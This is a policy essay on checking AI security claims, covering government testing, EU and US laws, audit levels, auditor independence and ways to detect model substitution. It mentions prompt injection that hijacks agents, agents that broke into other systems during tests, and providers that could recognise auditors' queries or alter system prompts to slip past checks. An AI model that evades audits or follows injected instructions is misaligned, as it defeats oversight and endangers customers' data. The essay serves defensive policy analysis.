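Confidentiality may make developers more willing to share unreleased models, because they risk losing trade secrets and might refuse if every weakness became public before they could respond. The early cooperation of OpenAI and Google fits this argument but doesn't prove it, since companies also had other reasons to cooperate. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

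Publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the flaw would be reckless, but that doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. In its public assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI reported how many known attacks it tried and how many succeeded, which is useful to customers without giving criminals much help. The government could likewise publish how many models it had reviewed, what kinds of weakness it had looked for and what share of the weaknesses developers had fixed, even if the benchmark questions stayed classified permanently.

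### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and its director then decides which models meet it. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the director would apply a faulty standard, and no outside expert could notice.

It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. They don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

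This would be an improvement, because a second group of experts could catch errors without revealing secrets to the public. But the centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers. They already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the Software Engineering Institute helped build Gold Eagle's system for receiving reports. A centre might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark is poor. Letting the centres also report directly to Congress would reduce that risk.

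The proposal would also change little for customers. They would know that somebody else had checked the NSA's work, but they still couldn't read the results, and the benchmark would still measure hacking ability. The Federation's second proposal would help them more directly by having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital could then see whether it qualifies and challenge a decision that seems to favour a competitor.

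Other critics want larger changes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge. The available evidence doesn't show that every frontier model needs a permit, so Thierer's description goes too far if that is what he means. But a developer that has watched the government take a rival's models off the market may feel unable to refuse a request, even if the law allows it to.

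### What a bank could infer

Suppose a bank wants to use a new model to answer customers' emails, and the developer says it took part in the government's programme. The bank can infer that the developer was willing to share the model with officials, but not that the model passed a security test, because the order doesn't define a pass.

Participation would be evidence of security only if developers of secure models were more likely to take part than those of insecure ones. In a hypothetical example, half of the leading closed models resist prompt injection well. If every developer takes part to please the government, a participating model still has only a 50% chance of being secure. If 90% of the secure models and 60% of the others take part, the chance rises to 60%, a small gain for a bank that may put thousands of customers' details at risk.

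Officials may also have found weaknesses that the developer then fixed, which would make the model safer. To rely on this, the bank would need to know what the officials found and whether anyone retested the repaired version. The developer may not be free to tell the bank, because the benchmark is classified and the order allows nondisclosure requirements.

Not taking part is also weak evidence. The framework leaves out open models, and Axios' sources expect it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. A small model with no access to customer accounts might suit the bank better than a model the framework covers. A purchasing rule that required participation could therefore exclude the safer choice.

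The bank would learn far more by becoming a trusted partner. Before the public release, it could connect the model to a copy of its email system, hide instructions in test messages and see whether the agent followed them. The bank would run this test itself, on the system it plans to use, and could keep the results. This route is also open to smaller banks, because the order names community banks among the organisations that agencies should help to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Without early access, the bank can run the same tests after release and wait for the results before letting the agent answer customers.

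Gold Eagle could help the bank differently, by speeding up repairs to the ordinary software it already uses. The bank can judge this without secret documents by recording when each patch arrives, how long its staff take to install it, and whether attackers had already begun to exploit the flaw.

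## What certification, audit and licensing rules for AI require

A bank that can't see the results of the government's tests might instead look for a product that complies with a law or holds a certificate. How much the bank learns from this depends on what the law or certificate required someone to check. Most current AI rules cover how a developer manages risk, and few require anyone to measure how well a finished product withstands attack.

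The table compares the European Union's AI Act, three US state laws, three proposals in Congress and five voluntary schemes. In the AI Act, a "high-risk" use is one that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as screening job applicants. A framework is a developer's published account of how it handles catastrophic risks. The verifiers in the US proposals are independent organisations that would assess developers or their models.

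| Rule | Subject of the check | Who checks | Standard | How often | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The system and its documents | The provider itself | The Act, plus official standards where they exist | Before sale and after a substantial change | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; removal from the market |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems that don't fully follow official standards | The provider's quality management and the system's documents | An outside body with a member state's approval | The Act | As above; a certificate lasts four years at most | No certificate, so no sale |
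| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious risks and the model's security | The developer; the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation | The Act | Throughout the model's life | Fines; restriction or withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | The framework and safety reports | No routine outside check | The law and the developer's own framework | A report with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
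| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The framework and safety reports | No routine outside check | The law and the developer's own framework | A report with each new model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Compliance with the rules on frameworks | An independent auditor that the developer hires | The law and the developer's own framework | Every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
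| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | The framework and whether it reduces risk enough | An auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | The regulator's minimum requirements; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Yearly audit, continuing assessment | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Each advanced model | Independent verifiers | The regulator's evaluations | Before release | No release |
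| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Each frontier model | Government evaluators inside the company | The government's safety standards | Before internal or public use | The Commerce Secretary can block release; civil penalties |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | The ISO standard | Three-year cycle with yearly surveillance | No certificate, or withdrawal |
| ETSI baseline standard | Security measures of developers and operators | Whoever the company or its customer chooses | The ETSI standard | Before release and after major updates | Whatever a contract or law provides |
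| HITRUST AI certification | Security controls around an AI system | An outside assessor, then HITRUST | HITRUST's requirements | Every one or two years | No certificate |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Auditors and testers | The AIUC-1 standard | Repeated tests | Loss of the certificate |
| CREST accreditation for testers who use AI | The testing company | CREST | CREST's requirements | At renewal | Loss of accreditation |

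### A security duty without a pass mark

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement that AI products be secure. High-risk systems must withstand outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protection must cover poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but it seems to cover attacks such as an email that makes an agent send out customer data.

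The Act sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of tests. It only requires protection that suits the circumstances and the risks. A provider that tries 31 known attacks and one that pays expert red teams for a month could both claim to comply.

For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system. For example, a company that sells AI for judging loan applications writes the technical documents, checks them against the Act and signs a declaration, with no outside body involved. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, are the main exception. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which the European Commission has officially listed as a way to meet the law, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system. ETSI's baseline is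 a European standard, but that alone doesn't make it harmonised. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the existing product rules determine whether an outside body takes part.

Without standards, more biometric systems need an outside assessment, but the assessors have only the general wording of the Act to apply. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same system.

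The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the postponement is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are in place first. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that businesses had worried about the original date for the same reason. Until the new dates, any compliance with Article 15 that a supplier advertises is voluntary.

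The Act handles updates better than Common Criteria does. A provider needs a new assessment only after a substantial change, and for systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. Customers therefore shouldn't have to give up a certified version to get a small security fix. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and replacing the model inside a product could completely change how well it resists attack.

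Separate rules, in force since August 2025, cover the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and protect them from theft. They don't need a certificate from an outside body before releasing a model.

### Audits of a developer's promises

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and follow it. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), finds the laws very similar in scope and substance except for the audits Illinois added.

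All three laws focus on catastrophic risk, which California's law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A prompt injection that makes a bank's agent leak a few thousand addresses would fall far below that threshold. The laws matter to the bank mainly because a developer that secures its weights and tests its models for extreme dangers may also be careful about smaller ones.

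California and New York let a developer write its own framework and hold the developer liable for breaking it. This gives an attorney general something definite to enforce, but it also rewards vague promises. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise of 160 hours of red teaming before each release.

From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check each year whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks. DLA Piper says the auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance or lack of it, assess its internal controls and make recommendations. The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the necessary material. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*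 (2026).

If a framework commits a developer to hiring outside red teamers and repairing serious flaws before every major release, an auditor could read the contract, compare the date of the red team's report with the release date, and check whether the repairs were made in between. These checks would expose a company that skipped the work or invented the evidence. But if the framework required testing only against a set of known attacks, the developer could pass the audit with a model that new attacks hijack most of the time.

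The law reduces this problem. Its text, from the Illinois General Assembly, requires a developer's framework to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. One outside group may therefore test the safeguards while another checks whether the developer followed its framework. The framework must also cover how the developer decides that a model has changed substantially, so an auditor can at least check whether the developer applied its definition consistently.

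The public may learn less than the auditor. Developers can redact whatever they consider necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. DLA Piper reads the law as requiring them to send the state only the redacted report, and finds no provision that explicitly entitles a state body to see the full version. The developer must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, which would help if a court later ordered disclosure. Cooley warns clients that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. This risk gives developers a reason to keep embarrassing findings out of the report.

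Illinois's fines are small for the developers subject to its audit. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of the smallest such developer's revenue, and $3 million for a repeat violation. By comparison, a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million for breaching its duties under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. In Illinois, the damage a published finding does to a developer's reputation may matter more than the fine.

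Illinois also forbids developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This resembles a licence, but the state doesn't have to assess the model before it is released.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December, when none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

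Only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The regulator would rely on independent verifiers for testing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the White House denies that it approves releases.

The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before public release. Internal testing matters because the models that broke into other companies' systems during the summer included an unreleased one. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, referred to such cases when the outline appeared in November, arguing that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*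 (2026)). The Commerce Secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the Act was signed. Even if the president signed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audits.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, revised it in November, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version had more detail on verification. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that version would have each of the largest developers hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

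Supporters of this approach think that lawmakers can't write good test methods into a statute. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, prefers a competitive market of verifiers who can keep improving their methods. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving out detailed technical standards. They have a good point. If a statute in January 2025 had required tests with the best-known hijacking attacks, it would not have covered the new attack that CAISI published that month.

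Competition among verifiers could also let developers shop for approval. Suppose there are five verifiers, and each has an independent 80% chance of rejecting an inadequate framework. A developer that hires one at random has a 20% chance of wrongful approval. If it can quietly consult all five and hire whichever approves, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Certifiers who depend on fees from applicants can also become lenient, as happened with the privacy seals. The July bill would have required a government watchdog to report each year on the verifiers' independence from the industry. Having the regulator assign verifiers, or making developers disclose every verifier they consulted, would address the problem more directly.

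Two careful verifiers could also reach opposite verdicts from identical test results. The July standard requires them to weigh benefits against risks, and one might expect the model to speed up medical research while the other doesn't.

Federal law could also remove state requirements. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER bill targeted state laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, and would have barred states from imposing new audit duties. A September Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three December proposals would displace stronger state laws, so the Illinois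 audits would remain in force.

Developers may need outside auditors much sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The value of these audits to customers will depend on what the auditors examine and publish.

### Voluntary certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of ISO 27001. Auditors check whether an organisation has assigned responsibility for its AI systems and assessed their risks, but not how well any product resists attack. The certificate helps a customer rule out suppliers with no process.

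HITRUST's AI certification covers security controls around a particular AI system, such as who can change the model or reach its data. These controls are worth checking, but they don't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to hijack an AI agent. A company can say it follows ETSI's standard without any outside check, so a customer should ask who did the assessment and whether it covered the standard's recommendations as well as its requirements.

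AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents, ties its certificate to repeated testing and insurance. Repeated testing suits products that change every few weeks. Insurance gives someone other than the developer a financial reason to get the assessment right, which TRUSTe lacked. In a hypothetical example, an insurer charges each client $50,000 a year to cover losses of up to $1 million. If more than 5% of clients suffer a full loss in a year, claims exceed premiums, so the insurer has good reason to find out which agents are easy to hijack.

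That reason weakens when many clients depend on the same model. With 200 such clients, the insurer collects $10 million a year, but one new attack that worked on all of them could cost it $200 million. It might respond by excluding such attacks or lowering the limit on claims. Customers should read the policy's exclusions, because an insurer that won't cover prompt injection is probably not confident that anyone can prevent it.

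CREST accredits security testing companies, and its accreditation for testers who use AI can help a customer decide which reports to trust. The customer also needs to know which of the company's staff did the work, because the quality of a test depends so much on individual skill.

### Why Britain began with the testers

Britain has tried to raise professional standards among people who provide AI assurance before it certifies their methods or companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which it valued at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent providers made up a relatively small part of the market. The department thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

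A market growing that fast will attract companies that don't know how to test AI, and most customers can't tell a good assessment from a bad one. The department considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the companies that employ them. It chose to start with the professionals. Certifying a method or accrediting a company requires a settled standard, and AI assurance has few. A profession can begin with a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills, then develop the standards needed to certify methods and accredit companies.

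This order makes sense, but it only partly protects customers. A qualified tester will still miss serious flaws if the client allows only two days and no access to the agent's tools. The register would also need a meaningful test of skill. Candidates could attack a system where examiners had planted weaknesses, which would reveal more than an exam on vocabulary. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, so its successors will decide how far to take the plan.

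### The case for licensing

Licensing differs from the other arrangements mainly in that a developer who lacks test evidence must wait until the tests are done. Under the emergency power in the July FRONTIER bill, a release would normally go ahead even if nobody had tested the model properly, because the Commerce Secretary had to find that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and a provisional order expired after 45 days.

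That difference matters most when a release can't be undone. The government was able to take two of Anthropic's models out of use in June because Anthropic ran them on its own systems. A mistake about a model hosted this way might mean days of exposure. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can copy them within hours, and no later order will retrieve the copies.

Licensing also reaches developers who would not volunteer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments extend only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The incidents during the summer's security tests support part of their argument but don't show that a release licence would have helped, because some of the harm came from testing before release. A rule on safe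 testing would fit those cases better.

Liability is the main alternative to requiring permission in advance, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The prospect of paying damages should make a company careful about ordinary losses, but it works less well for disasters. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay for only a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Requiring permission in advance adds most when the possible harm is greater than the company could pay for.

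### The case against licensing

A licence can't give more assurance than the tests it relies on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the audits and evaluations of severe risks in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that don't yet exist. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards weren't ready.

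If licensing depends on an unreliable test, the regulator can refuse harmless models and license dangerous ones. Suppose 100 models apply for a licence and 10 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the others. The regulator then refuses eight dangerous models and nine harmless ones, and licenses two dangerous ones. The nine mistaken refusals are justified if each dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but probably not if the worst outcome is a leaked customer list. In either case, customers may trust the two dangerous models more because the government approved them.

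Approval delays can also make people less secure. Suppose a developer has a new model ready every four months and approval takes two months. Customers then spend half their time using an older model while a better one awaits approval. If attackers can hijack the old model in 8% of attempts and the new one in 2%, attacks succeed four times as often during the delay as they would with the new model. A licensing law could let developers release security fixes at once and report them afterwards, but the regulator would need a way to stop them from labelling a new model as a fix.

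The cost of a licence falls hardest on small companies. A $5 million review takes 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. The July FRONTIER bill limited this problem by requiring a verifier only for developers that had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. But a threshold based on money also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, the kind of gap a licence is supposed to close.

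Incumbents can lobby for strict rules that keep out rivals or for rules too weak to constrain their own work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models, which critics could see as a way to keep out rivals. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft from Anthropic was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after the criticism. Outsiders could object because the draft became public, which they can't do when officials and companies settle the terms in private.

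These objections are strongest against licensing AI products in general. A bank's email assistant, for example, is one of thousands of such products, its failures are usually limited, and the bank can switch it off. Independent tests, liability and a power to order withdrawal would address most of the danger at lower cost. The case for a licence is much stronger for the few models that could help someone cause mass casualties, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. Even for these models, the regulator would need tests that new attacks don't easily defeat, and it would have to publish enough about the tests for outsiders to notice when they stop working.

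## What evidence would let an outsider check a security claim

To check an AI developer's security claim, a regulator needs access to the system and the records behind it. Customers rarely get that access, so they depend on an independent assessor who does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI use only public information and public products. When developers share private information, they negotiate separate terms with each assessor and seldom publish them. They can also influence what the assessor examines, when, and how much of the result becomes public.

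### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Each level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
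| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model's answers, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, test logs and decision records; staff in several departments | That the parts examined are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
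| 3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography holds, and that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

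Suppose a developer says that outside red teams attack every model before release and that it fixes what they find. At level 1, an auditor could read the policy, attack one model for three weeks and report that nothing obviously contradicted the claim. At level 2, the auditor could rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and check the release records, which would expose sloppy work and selective reporting. At level 3, the auditor would watch release decisions as they happened. At level 4, the auditor would try to catch a developer that goes to great lengths to cheat, such as by secretly running a copy of the model without its safeguards.

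Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice because only some very recent assessments have reached it. A level 1 assessment wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. In January 2026, they estimated that assessments could reach level 2 by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

Levels 3 and 4 depend on tools that aren't ready. To rule out a secret training run, for example, an auditor has to account for how the company used all its processors, which is technically difficult. Auditors also need to examine models without exposing them to theft. OpenMined's PySyft software lets a tester and a developer work together while each keeps its own secrets, but Anthropic and UK AISI have tried it only on small systems that weren't in public use. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible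 by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they would probably benefit if audits became common. The levels are still useful to a customer because they show which statements an auditor checked and which the auditor only repeated.

A thorough audit can also miss weaknesses outside its scope. A company might protect its public chatbot well but leave the stored weights easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions.

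### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client. The problem is worse for small firms, and many AI assessors are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A $1 million audit would provide 25% of the revenue of an AI audit firm that earns $4 million a year. The firm would need $10 million in revenue to keep that share at 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, because there are so few frontier developers.

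Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections used in financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing a company and working for it, and not sell consulting to companies they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for easy terms. The fee must not depend on the result, but even an auditor on a fixed fee hopes for repeat business. They therefore want someone other than the audited company to pay, and they make this a condition of level 3. They called for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026.

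The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims currently rely entirely on tests by developers or by assessors they choose. This is a fair description of most private testing, but it overlooks government tests such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits them and discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials.

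Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Under its conditions, evaluators who work inside AI companies would keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

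Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independence. In an invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and leaves to found an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the AI company. While the man is evaluating the company's model, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and donors can keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

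Bak-Coleman's earlier *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes many of the forum's members as closely tied to one another, to the industry and to the same group of charities. Such ties don't prove that any result is biased, and many people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties. A pending job offer is a more serious conflict, but job offers are easy to forbid during an audit and for a year or two afterwards.

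Private evaluators, like government testers, fear losing access to the next model, and independent funding doesn't remove that fear. A multi-year contract could reduce it if the developer had no right to cancel after a bad result.

Customers should also ask what the outsiders were brought in to do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for large AI developers, notes that some third parties mainly provide extra expertise or staff and do little to check the developer's claims. Their work may improve the product, but it isn't independent verification.

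### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors need employees who will speak openly to them. In October 2026, a dispute arose at OpenAI over how openly employees may speak. The company had brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports on 2 October that some material may have reached an outside AI safety organisation.

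Both sides gave their accounts a week later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called these a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

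OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or which rules they broke, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something that company policy forbids. The researchers fear that communications about their dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, which could happen whichever account is right. An auditor who interviews nervous staff will learn less and may not realise it.

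A contract could prevent some of these disputes by listing what staff may tell the auditor, providing a secure channel that records what they send, and requiring a neutral arbiter to examine any alleged breach before the company punishes anyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend written access agreements, quick mediation of disputes and protected channels for whistleblowers.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

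An honest audit can still mislead a customer if the provider runs a different model from the one audited. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider secretly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. To save money, the provider might use a smaller model, or the same model with its weights stored less precisely. It could make the switch for only some requests, or recognise an auditor's questions and use the advertised model only for those.

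The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The auditor includes the tested model's fingerprint in the report, and a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can compare it with the fingerprint of its own copy. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't work for a model that the customer reaches over the internet, because the provider could quote the correct fingerprint and run a different model.

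Secure hardware can close part of that gap through a process called attestation:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor.
2. When the provider loads the model, the processor computes the fingerprint of the software and weights.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old reply.
4. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
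5. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and the fingerprint against the one in the audit report.

The processor doesn't have to prove each calculation, so attestation adds little work to each answer. But it shows only what one processor has loaded. If a provider attests one machine and sends half the requests to another, the customer can detect this only if every answer must be signed by an attested processor. The fingerprint must also cover the system prompt and filters, since a change to either can make the same model easier to attack. The customer also has to trust the chip, and the flaw in Infineon's security chips went undetected through about 80 evaluations.

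A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider check a claim without trusting the chip. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. The main drawback is that producing the proof for a large model takes far more computing than producing the answer.

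Spot checks could reduce the number of these proofs needed. The provider would record a fingerprint of every answer as it gave it, and the customer would later choose 50 answers at random and demand proofs for those. The provider must not know in advance which answers the customer will choose. If 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the chance that all 50 were genuine would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Passing every check would show that the right model answered, but not whether it resists attack.

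A customer can also look for signs of substitution in the text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method for an auditor who has a copy of the advertised model. The auditor sends the provider 200 prompts and calculates how surprising the advertised model finds each word of the replies. Each reply gets the score

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(total variance)

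The expected surprise and the variance are calculated as if the advertised model had written the reply. If it did, the score is usually close to 0, and in theory only about one reply in 740 scores above 3. An honest provider can shift all the scores by making the model's word choice more or less random, so the method first corrects for that shift. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate ways to run the model.

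In tests on 26 honest services, the method wrongly flagged a service at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and settings. It did worst with an earlier release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. In that case, it never detected a substitute writing 10% of the replies, and detected one writing 25% only 7% of the time. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

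At that price, a customer could repeat the audit often. If each audit had an independent 69% chance of catching a dishonest provider, at least one of three audits would catch it 97% of the time. But with a 6.9% false alarm rate, at least one of three would also flag an honest provider about 19% of the time, so a customer should ask the provider about an alarm before accusing it of dishonesty.

The method has two drawbacks for security. A bank can't use it on a closed model because the bank doesn't have the weights, although an auditor with deeper access could. It also deliberately treats a default system prompt as legitimate variation, so a provider could pass the audit after changing an instruction that had helped the model resist prompt injection.

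### When a result expires

The running system may not stay the same as the one tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks when a developer turns on a new tool, loosens a filter or sends some users to a different version. As a hypothetical example, if a developer makes 20 small changes a month and each has a 2% chance of weakening security, the chance that at least one does so is 33% after a month and 70% after three.

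Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the finding to remain valid. If one of them changes, the certificate should lose its status or drop to a lower level until someone reviews the change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the system's behaviour and settings.

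Nobody has yet settled how large a change must be to require a new audit. A fingerprint doesn't show the size of a change, because correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt alters it just as replacing the model does. The developer and auditor could agree in advance which changes suspend the result immediately, such as a new model or tool, and which only go into a log that the auditor samples later, such as a reworded greeting. Without such an agreement, the developer will decide under commercial pressure whether its own update requires a new audit.

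### From evidence to an argument

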